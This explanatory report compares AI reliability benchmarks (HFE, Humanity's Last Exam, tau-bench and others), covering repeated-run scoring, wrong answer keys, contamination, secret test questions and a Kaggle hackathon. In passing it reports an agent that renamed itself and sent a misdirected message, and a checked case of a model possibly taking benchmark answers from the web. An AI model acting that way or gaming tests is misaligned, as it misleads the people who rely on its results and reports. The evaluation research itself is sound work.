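An agent's own confidence may not help find its mistakes either. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), agents running on five OpenAI models succeeded in 93% of their attempts at a benchmark, but their average confidence in their work was only 32.1%. Their ratings were no better than random guesses at separating correct work from incorrect, so a person who checked only the low-confidence results would have gained nothing over checking results at random.

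An agent that looks up the wrong order can notice and look up the right one, losing only a few seconds, but some mistakes can't be undone. Yao and colleagues describe a case from τ-bench in which a customer wanted to exchange two items and the shop allowed only one exchange request per order. The agent exchanged one item first and then couldn't exchange the other.

The number of steps an agent takes doesn't reliably indicate its risk. The agent that renamed itself took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent, when it changed its account name and sent the misdirected message.

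### Repeated tests of agents

τ-bench is an early example of a test that runs agents repeatedly. Its retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. It succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received all the information requested. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

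If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of passing each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was higher, so its failures clustered on particular tasks, though far less than Astra's do on HFE.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In just over half, the agent had entered a wrong detail or given the customer wrong or incomplete information, including wrong total prices. This is some evidence that mistakes in basic skills can make a longer task fail. But later researchers found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so some agents lost points for correct work.

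*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company's help desk, where the customer also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of single runs there, compared with 74% in retail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on telephone tasks as on airline tasks in single runs, but its score fell faster on telephone tasks when several runs all had to succeed.

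Barres and colleagues broke down results by task length for two OpenAI models, and both succeeded on almost none of the tasks that required more than seven actions. That looks like errors compounding, but the longer tasks also involved harder kinds of problems. Both models are long out of date, so the pattern matters more now than the exact scores.

Kelly and colleagues cite both benchmarks, along with Allcock (2026), among the few leading tests that explicitly measure consistency over repeated runs. Newer tests still show a gap between how often models succeed once and how often they succeed repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks, and ran each task 20 times per model.

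| Model | Correct on a single run | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Kimi-K3 solved more of the tasks at least once, but Claude Opus 5 solved three and a half times as many every time. A company that could easily check each result and try again might prefer Kimi-K3, but one that had to accept the first result would do much better with Claude. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single runs, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%.

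A model's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten model setups on particle physics software, with five runs of each of its 28 main tasks. The average scores varied by only about 1.3 percentage points from run to run, but 49 of the 280 combinations of setup and task passed in some runs and failed in others.

### Princeton's reliability scores

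In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to measure more than repeated success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for errors, and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and files. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each instruction and deliberately made tools fail. They also recorded how well each agent judged its own chance of success and how serious its rule violations were.

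The agents' accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but their overall reliability score rose only a little. Most agents coped well with the broken tools, but many had more trouble with rewording. That fits HFE's use of variants, although the Princeton rewordings left the task unchanged and HFE's variants often change the answer.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers define consistency. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent goes from always failing a task to solving it in four runs out of five, its consistency score therefore drops from 1 to 0.36, even though the agent has become much more useful.

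Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows the effect. Its least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has a consistency score of 0.80 on this measure, while its most accurate, at 80.0%, has 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that was separate from ability, and this one is. But pass^k is a better guide to whether an agent will succeed every time, because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

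### Why HFE stops at one answer

Kelly and colleagues call reliability "equally critical in agentic workflows", but they limited HFE to single answers so they could test the model without the software around it.

The software around a model can greatly affect how consistently an agent completes tasks. *STAGE* (2026) compared agents that used the same model with and without a system that guides them through a structured workflow. In 18 comparisons, the system raised the share of tasks that agents completed on all three runs by 7.5 to 66 percentage points. If HFE had tested agents, a high score could have come from good software around a mediocre model.

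The software around a model can also make it look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one collection, a content filter shut down the lead agent. The program then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so those answers are not evidence that the model reasoned badly.

Because of its simpler design, HFE can't measure whether a model recovers from its mistakes. Two models with the same HFE score could perform very differently on a long job if one checks its work and the other doesn't.

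### Should such a model work unsupervised?

One view is that a model that fails simple tasks unpredictably should not work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate can be enough for an assistant, but not for a system that works alone if nobody can predict which 10% of tasks it will fail. An assistant's user can catch a bad answer before it does harm, but an unattended agent could send a refund to the wrong customer before anyone notices the mistake.

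This argument is persuasive for work that resembles HFE's questions, such as counting stock in photographs. Asking Astra again would seldom fix its errors, and nobody can tell in advance which picture it will get wrong. But the argument is too strong as a general rule. People averaged only 90.8% on HFE's original questions, and they routinely work unsupervised, usually in jobs where they can correct mistakes or where a single mistake does little damage.

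The opposing view is that a score on questions chosen because models fail them predicts little about any particular job. A company that uses a model to sort emails has no obvious reason to care whether the model can name the colors of letters in a neon sign. Princeton's results support this view. Its researchers found that an agent can be reliable on open-ended tasks but struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse. If reliability on one agent test doesn't carry over well to another, there is little reason to expect reliability on single questions to carry over to a whole job.

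HFE was only released in late November 2026, and no published study appears to have compared its scores with performance in real use. A simple correlation would not be enough to show that inconsistency on easy questions matters for longer work, because more capable models tend to do better at most things. A useful study would give several models the same job with the same software and check whether HFE scores predicted their failures better than a general ability score did.

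Thinkingbox offers a small hint that consistency on easy questions might carry over to longer work. GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on repeated success than on single runs in Thinkingbox, and GPT-6.2 Astra's answers on HFE also vary little between attempts. But this evidence comes from two versions of one model family, each on a different test. HFE results are a good reason to test a model before trusting it with unsupervised work, but they can't replace that testing.

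### Testing a model for a particular job

The most informative test runs examples of the job itself several times each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more runs where results vary or mistakes would do more harm. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing score. Repeated runs are needed even with the model's randomness set to zero, because differences in hardware and in how a provider groups requests can still change the output.

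A small test can miss an unreliable model. A model that fails one time in ten still has a 4% chance of passing 30 independent runs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs with no failures, and each run should use a different example. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) explains that repeated runs on the same input are correlated, so running one example 300 times gives little information about how the model will do on another.

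The examples should also vary in wording. Rabanser and colleagues mention a customer who might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". Real messages from past customers are a good source of this variation, including typos and missing details that a tester might not think to invent. For an agent that uses a database, the tester can also rename a column or change the date format.

A company choosing between models should also repeat the comparison. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) found that adding a second run removed about 83% of the cases in which a single run ranked models in the wrong order.

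The success rate a model needs depends on what an error costs. Suppose a person can check each result for $1 and would catch every mistake. If a mistake costs $20, skipping the check saves money as long as the model is wrong less than once in 20 results. If a mistake costs $2,000, the limit is once in 2,000. Showing that a model meets that limit would take about 6,000 test runs without a failure, so most companies would find it easier to pay for the check.

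People don't have to check everything an agent does. It can search and write drafts freely but wait for a person's approval before it sends a payment or deletes a file. Undoing the agent's work afterward is a weaker protection. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the rules, so the agent would have made the same mistake again.

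## How does it compare with Humanity's Last Exam?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, created it with Scale AI, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 in *Humanity's Last Exam*, which *Nature* published a year later as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Samuel Albanie co-wrote both that paper and HFE's.

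One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Most questions require graduate-level expertise or very specialized knowledge, and 41% are about mathematics. Each question has either a short exact answer or a list of options, so a program can mark it.

### How its makers found the questions

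The makers of Humanity's Last Exam called for questions worldwide on 16 September 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on the leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without a picture. If the question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered it correctly, because that might have been a lucky guess. This filter was slightly looser than the rule Texas A&M University describes.

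Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models couldn't answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these down, and Scale AI reports that the first public version had 3,000. The makers then paid people to report errors and removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search, which left 2,500.

HFE's makers also looked for questions that models fail, though one error in 20 answers was enough for a question to qualify. Models therefore scored lower on both tests at first than they would have on unselected questions of the same difficulty. The effect was enormous for HLE, and the *Nature* paper says its low scores are "partially by design".

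Even so, o1 scored 8.0% on a test made almost entirely of questions that it had failed. The paper attributes this to models answering inconsistently. If o1 had a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, the question had a 90% chance of passing the filter, and o1 could still get it right in the final test. The inconsistency that HFE measures therefore also affected HLE's first results. HLE's makers treated it as noise and warned that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

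### Scores from launch to late 2026

All the scores below are for the full set of 2,500 questions, including those with pictures. "Tools" usually means the model could search the web and run code.

| Date | Model | Score | Tools | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | GPT-4o | 2.7% | No | HLE's makers |
| Launch | o1 | 8.0% | No | HLE's makers |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | No | HLE's makers |
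| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Yes | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | No | Scale AI |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | Yes | Moonshot |

The Chinese company Moonshot reported the 70.0% score in its own launch figures. It is the highest of the 16 results in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a list of published scores. In August, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Those scores are presumably without tools, because Anthropic reported 64.5% for Fable 5 with tools.

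Tools can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's leaderboard of 1 May, on which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 44.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.2%. AI Stats, another collection of published scores, lists the same models at 58.7% and 54.7% with tools. Other differences in the test settings may explain part of those gains. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes many rankings for also mixing full-test scores with scores on the text-only questions.

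Web access creates another problem. HLE's questions and answers are public, so a model that searches for a question may find the answer key. According to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Another Claude model then read the records of each attempt, and Anthropic counted an answer as wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a source. Blocking websites doesn't help if a model saw the questions in training, so the *Nature* paper separately lists models released after HLE.

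Artificial Analysis has since moved the original HLE to its list of older evaluations and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, so the table can't include the newest models' HLE-Diamond results.

### The two tests side by side

| | HLE | HFE |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,500 questions | 544 prompts in 136 families |
| With a picture | About 14% | 58% |
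| Difficulty | Usually graduate level | Most people can answer |
| Who can check an answer | A specialist, and sometimes only a few | Almost anyone |
| Main score | Share of questions correct on one attempt | Share of families with every answer correct |
| Secrecy | All 2,500 public, plus separate private sets | 112 prompts public |
| Highest score | 70.0%, with tools | 92.4%, without tools |

Similar percentages mean very different things on the two tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.6% on HFE, and a preview version of it scored 46.4% on HLE. The preview version got more than half of the HLE questions wrong, but Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly got most individual HFE prompts right, because a single error loses most of a family's credit.

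HLE has more questions than HFE, so its scores are more precise. The margin of error was 1.7 points for GPT-5 on HLE and 4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra on HFE. HFE's repeated attempts don't close this gap, because they add no new questions.

HLE also measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which HFE doesn't. It has each model rate its confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Answers that a model rates at 90% should be right nine times out of ten. At launch, GPT-4o's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 89 points. GPT-5's was 50. Confidence matters more on HLE's questions than on HFE's because someone who asks about hummingbird tendons usually can't tell whether the answer is right, while someone who asks how many mugs there are can count them again.

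Human experts score about 90% on HLE questions in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. HFE's raters averaged a similar 90.8%, but they needed no special training. No single expert could come close to 90% on all of HLE, because it covers more than a hundred subjects.

According to the *Nature* paper, a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not show that a model can do research on its own. A high score on HFE shows that a model has few weak spots in 20 kinds of easy task. Neither score is much evidence of how well a model does the ordinary professional work that lies between the two, such as drafting a contract or planning a building project.

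### Wrong answers in HLE

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check HLE's biology and chemistry questions against published studies. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

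HLE's selection rule made errors like these likely. Suppose contributors write 100 questions, of which five have a wrong answer key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The models are marked wrong on all five bad questions, even if their answers are right, and on 19 good ones. If the makers keep only the 24 questions marked wrong, five of them, or 21%, have a wrong key. Careful human review can then remove the bad questions, but checking a question about unfamiliar research takes much more than a few minutes.

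The makers replied in the *Nature* paper that they had commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected. They argue that a single reviewer is not enough, because in several cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the question. From a sample of 200 questions, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole test.

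The makers' argument for using several reviewers is convincing, and it explains much of the difference between 18% and 29%. Their reply is weaker where they say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard for outsiders to confirm in published work. In the same paper, they promise that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Even a rate of 15.4% would mean about 385 disputed questions.

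Later checks also found many problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, depended on the maximum number of times a part would be loaded. The answer key assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard.

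In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which isn't scored, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. On text questions whose wording or answer they changed, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Scores on all the text questions rose by about 8 to 12 points, which suggests that they changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of them.

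The gain may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so they were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when models disagreed with it than when models matched it. Some of their corrections are also debatable. One question concerns a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asks what share of the words the second model should accept if the two models are identical. HLE's answer was slightly less than 100%, because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. The original answer may be correct for real machines, so the question needed clearer wording at least as much as a new answer.

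Wrong answer keys also distort the measure of a model's confidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points after the revision, because much of its apparent overconfidence came from correct answers being marked wrong.

If about 15% of HLE's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly would score only about 85%. Once the best models come within a few points of that, a higher score could mean that a model has learned some of the wrong answers in the key. HLE's makers have started a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, partly so that researchers can switch to it before this happens.

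### Do easy questions avoid the problem?

HFE largely avoids wrong answer keys. Anyone can check most of its answers by looking at the picture or rereading the prompt, without having to find a decades-old paper. Astra's results support this too, since it matched the reference answer on at least five of six attempts for 532 of the 544 prompts. Unless it happened to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, at most 12 prompts, or about 2%, can have a clearly wrong reference answer. A similar check is impossible on HLE because models score low there, and a mismatch could easily be the model's own mistake.

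Ambiguous wording is harder to rule out. In the sample question about mugs, the model has to count those "in the forefront" that have no steam rising from them, but the question doesn't define where the forefront ends. If one mug stands a little behind the others, a model could reasonably include it and answer 5 instead of 4. A faint wisp of steam could also make the count unclear. In the question about the neon sign, a blue-green letter could reasonably be called blue or green.

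A model that consistently interprets a question in the less common way will fail on every attempt. That looks exactly like a persistent failure to count, and most of Astra's errors are persistent. The check with human raters should have caught seeds that people interpret differently, but it didn't cover the variants. For example, a mug that was clearly in front in the original photograph might be halfway back in a variant.

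A review by Kelly and colleagues found that about 3% of wrong answers were possibly correct or defensible. The share could be higher among the best models, because they make far fewer real mistakes than weak models, while an ambiguous prompt can lead any model to an answer that is marked wrong. If the defensible answers were spread evenly over the 18 models, each would have about ten, which is about 14% of Astra's 73 errors but a tiny part of a weak model's.

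Because of how HFE is scored, a faulty prompt also affects a model's score more than it would on HLE. One faulty question can change an HLE score by at most 0.04 points, while one faulty HFE prompt can make a model fail a whole family, which is worth about 0.7 points. HFE's answer key must therefore have far fewer errors than HLE's.

The question about the mugs would test counting better if it asked about those "closest to the camera" instead of those "in the forefront". A model that misunderstands "in the forefront" has made a mistake about language, but HFE lists the question under Object Counting. The original wording is defensible, because people rarely define their terms when they ask a chatbot something, and a useful assistant should understand the phrase as most people would.

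### What "first" and "last" mean

The "last" in HLE's name originally meant that it was designed to be, in Phan and colleagues' words, "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". In other words, once models could pass it, there would be little point in writing another broad test of academic questions with fixed answers. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* adds that the "apocalyptic name" isn't meant to suggest the end of human relevance.

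The version in *Nature* is more modest, calling HLE "an expert-level" benchmark instead of "the final" one. Its title leaves out the name Humanity's Last Exam, and its main text uses the initials instead. HLE has also not been final in practice, since researchers now use several corrected or updated versions.

HFE's name suggests an exam near the beginning of a person's education. People learn in the order the two names imply, since someone who can translate Palmyrene could already count and name colors as a child. If models developed the same way, a model that did better than another on Humanity's Last Exam should do at least as well on HFE.

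The current leading models don't follow that pattern. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 did best on HLE-Diamond. GPT-6.2 Astra came second, and GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon did worse. On HFE, the other three all scored higher than Fable. Carbon's lead over Fable could be luck, but Astra's is too large for that.

This is good evidence that the tests measure different things, though it doesn't show which difference between them matters most. HFE's questions are easier, it repeats them, and it uses pictures four times as often. Any of these could explain why Fable does relatively badly. The abilities the tests measure also overlap somewhat. One HLE question asks for every closed syllable in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. To answer it, a model needs expert knowledge of ancient pronunciation and must also go through the verse without missing a syllable, which is much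 like an HFE task.

Repeating hard questions would help separate the effects of difficulty and consistency. Zhai and colleagues asked each model HLE's text-only questions five times but reported only the average. Counting the questions a model got right all five times would give that part of HLE a strict score like HFE's. If Fable still beat Astra on that score, Fable's problem on HFE would probably come from the easy questions or the pictures. If Astra moved ahead, the likelier explanation would be that it is more consistent in general.

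## How is the test kept secret and current, and what does the Kaggle hackathon ask for?

A language model can answer a test question correctly without having the skill being tested if the question and answer were in its training data, just as a student who has seen the exam paper in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject. Researchers call this problem contamination. A model trained on the question about the neon sign and its answer may learn to write "green; yellow; white; blue; blue" in reply, and still be unable to find the third letter of a word on any other sign. This can happen without anyone cheating, because Rojas and Faisal both printed the answer in their articles about HFE, and a program that collects web pages for training could pick up either one.

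A model that can search the web may also find answers during the test, as it can with HLE. According to Rojas, HFE runs in containers (closed-off software environments) with no internet access, so a model can't look anything up. To keep the questions out of training data, Google DeepMind has published only 112 of the 544 prompts and keeps the other 432 private. The public ones have a CC-BY-4.0 license, which lets anyone copy, change and republish them with credit.

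HLE relies much less on secrecy. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, ranks models on the public questions. It also has a private set for checking whether models have overfitted to the public ones, but it doesn't report their scores on it.

HFE's main score combines public and private prompts, so memorizing the public ones could still raise it a little. If Google DeepMind kept families whole when it divided the test, 28 of the 136 families are public. A model that had memorized all 28 would gain about a fifth of the points it now misses, assuming it currently does equally well on both parts. That is 1.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaggle could prevent this by ranking models on the private families alone.

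Secrecy doesn't stop a company from training a model for this style of question. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) attributes rising HLE scores to models getting better at the kinds of questions HLE contains, because the benchmark has become a target. A company that wanted a better HFE score could study the 112 public prompts and make thousands of its own pictures of neon signs and coffee mugs. Users would benefit if its model then got better at reading and counting in general. But if the model got better only at pictures like HFE's, the private questions wouldn't reveal this, because the same team wrote them in the same style, so questions from other people would be a better check.

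### What outsiders can check

Anyone can use the public prompts to look for wrong answers and unclear wording, and to judge whether the variants are as easy as the originals. Researchers can also rerun a model with a different grader, or let it use tools and see how many errors disappear.

Twenty-eight families are too few to confirm the ranking. The margins of error are more than double those with 136 families, at about 9 points for Astra and 14 for Carbon, so even Astra's 12-point lead over Carbon could be due to chance. Results for single skills would be even less reliable, because each of the 20 subcategories would have only one or two families.

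Outsiders also can't confirm that the private answer key is correct. Even if they checked all 112 public prompts and found nothing wrong, about a dozen of the private prompts could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that the public prompts are a fair sample. Kelly and colleagues call the public part "stratified", meaning they matched its mix of categories to the whole test, but they may also have preferred to publish their clearest questions.

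The most direct test for memorization is to compare a model's public and private scores, which only Google DeepMind can do. For a single model, this comparison would detect only large effects. Carbon's two scores, for example, would have to differ by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Sending secret questions to a rival

The private questions are secret from the public, but not from the companies whose models take the test. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their leading models for download, so Google DeepMind has to send the questions to wherever those models run, usually the owner's servers or a cloud provider's. The questions still reach those servers when a model has no web access.

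The first round included at least four models from each of the two companies and sent every prompt to each model six times, so each company's models received more than 10,000 requests containing private questions. Claude and GPT models had received some of the questions even earlier, in the May and June trial that selected the seeds.

The requests don't include the reference answers. That would give HLE some protection, because a company would need specialists to work out the answers. But HFE's questions are easy by design, so one person spending 20 seconds on each could write an answer key for all 432 in about two and a half hours. HFE therefore depends more than HLE on keeping its questions secret.

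There is no evidence that any company has trained a model on HFE's private questions. Contracts can forbid such training, and Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and not logging requests have long protected outside testers' prompts at Google. But a tester usually can't confirm that a company has deleted a prompt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of questions it calls "semi-private". That term would also describe HFE's 432 questions more accurately than "private" does.

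### Double-blind evaluations

Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, announced in August 2026, was an attempt to solve this problem. Normally, either the tester risks exposing its questions by sending them to the company, or the company risks losing valuable intellectual property by handing its model to the tester.

The pilot used enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. An enclave can also produce cryptographic proof of which program it is running. The company puts its model into the enclave, the tester puts in the questions, and each side approves the code before it runs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two such tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark group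 MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried the same idea in 2024, but neither the model nor the data was secret. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset.

There is no sign that HFE uses double-blind testing. Using it would reverse the roles from the pilot, in which Google owned the model and outsiders held the questions. OpenAI, for example, would have to put Astra's weights in an enclave and trust that Google couldn't get them out. The pilot's enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, which a rival might not accept even with cryptographic proof, so a cloud company that neither side owns would be an easier choice. The pilot also tested only one small model from an older generation.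 Testing 18 models this way, including the largest, would take far more work and require every company's agreement.

A neutral organization could hold the questions instead. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes such a program at the US standards institute, in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in an isolated environment. HFE would also benefit because Google would no longer hold the answers to a test that its own models take. But companies would have to agree to take part, whereas anyone who pays for access can test a model over the internet.

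### How much room is left?

Even if every private question stays secret, HFE will stop separating the best models before any of them reaches 100%. A lead of less than 4.4 points could be luck, so once a model reaches 95.6%, no later model can clearly beat it. Astra scored 92.4%, only 3.2 points below that level. It got no credit on nine families, and a successor that solved five of those without losing credit on any others would score above 95.6%.

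That could happen soon. Gemini 4 Carbon's shortfall on HFE is about two thirds smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though part of that difference comes from how the questions were chosen. A new leader would need to cut Astra's shortfall by only 42%.

Scores on other tests have quickly approached 100%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, measured only 62.7% when it ran the same model with its standard software on its semi-private questions. A company could also announce a near-perfect result on HFE's questions by letting its model crop and enlarge the pictures, while the official leaderboard still showed room for improvement.

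Progress on HFE may be slower, though, because most of the remaining errors are visual and extra thinking does little to reduce them. Astra also failed 11 prompts on every attempt, and if a few of those have a faulty answer or ambiguous wording, even a perfect model would score below 100%. On balance, HFE will probably stop separating the top models in 2027.

Only new questions would do much to postpone this, because asking the existing ones more often would make little difference. If Astra had to answer every prompt correctly on all six attempts instead of four, its score would fall only from 92.4% to 91.9%, because it fails the same prompts nearly every time.

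HFE would still have uses after that. The weakest model in the first round scored 18.6%, so the test can distinguish between cheaper models for a good while longer. Developers could also run it on each new release to check that it hasn't lost skills an earlier version had.

### The hackathon

Google DeepMind plans to keep HFE difficult by collecting questions from the public. It announced a Kaggle hackathon with the test on 24 November. Entries close on 15 December 2026, so there are no winners yet.

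Kaggle's staff said in a conference talk about their AI evaluation work that Kaggle has more than 30 million members. Its members already know how to test a model, so Kaggle is a convenient place to look for model failures.

Entrants must submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. The prizes total $50,000, and Rojas reports that they are Kaggle merchandise, not cash. Faisal gives the same amount but doesn't say what form it takes. Neither describes the judging criteria or says what an entry must include besides the question. The criteria matter because a screenshot of one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has trouble with a question.

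If 1,000 people each try 50 easy questions on a model that has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, they will find about 500 failures. The model will answer nearly all of those questions correctly when asked again. Judges who want questions that reveal a lasting weakness should therefore run every promising entry several times, on several models. They should also show each one to people who haven't seen the answer, as Google DeepMind did with the seeds.

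Rojas says the winning entries are expected to help shape future versions of HFE, but this doesn't guarantee that they will be included. A winning question would need three variants before it could become a family, and Google DeepMind might prefer to write new questions about the weakness the entry revealed.

For an earlier contest on Kaggle, the DEV Community's *Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge* (2026) invited people to build a whole benchmark, on any subject, between 23 September and 11 October. They had to run it on real models and publish a post that linked to the benchmark and explained what they had tested, which models they had chosen and what they had learned. Five winners shared $2,500. Because everybody chose their own subject and method, that contest probably produced many small tests that can't be combined. The HFE hackathon collects single questions for one common test,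 which takes much less effort from each person but leaves the checking to the organizers.

HLE also used public submissions, with a much larger prize fund. In *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety offered prizes for quality or novelty and told people to avoid trick questions. It strongly recommended that question writers have at least five years' experience in a technical job or be PhD students or above, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy. Almost anyone can write a suitable question for HFE, and an undergraduate may do so as well as a professor.

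### What a crowd adds and what it distorts

Even a careful team of nine authors will tend to think of similar situations. Kaggle's members live in many countries and do many different jobs, so they will notice mistakes that never occurred to the authors. One might photograph a bus timetable and another a half-empty medicine box. The failures they find will also be current, because hackathon entrants can try their questions on Astra today.

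A prize for questions that models fail also skews what people submit. The easiest way to win may be to search for oddities, such as a photograph taken from a confusing angle or a sentence with a hidden second meaning. The requirement that questions be "everyday" helps only if judges enforce it strictly. Otherwise HFE could fill up with puzzles that models fail but hardly anyone would ask, and its scores would be even further from the error rate in ordinary use.

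Entries from the public are also harder to keep secret. To find out whether a model fails a question, entrants have to try it on the model, often in a consumer app, and some companies train on app conversations unless users opt out. Entrants may also post their best questions on social media. Google DeepMind could get around this by writing new private questions that test the same weaknesses as the winning ones.

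New questions also make scores hard to compare over time. Suppose Google DeepMind replaces a quarter of the families with new ones on which Astra scores 50%. Astra's total would drop from 92.4% to about 82%, even though the model hadn't changed. A newer model's score of 88% on the revised test would look worse than Astra's old score, but the newer model could well be better.

The usual remedy is to number the versions clearly and run the older models on the new one, which works only while companies keep those models available. Google DeepMind could also keep a fixed group of private families in every version, so that two models tested a year apart would have some questions in common. Those families would become less secret with each round, because every test of a rival's model sends them outside Google DeepMind.
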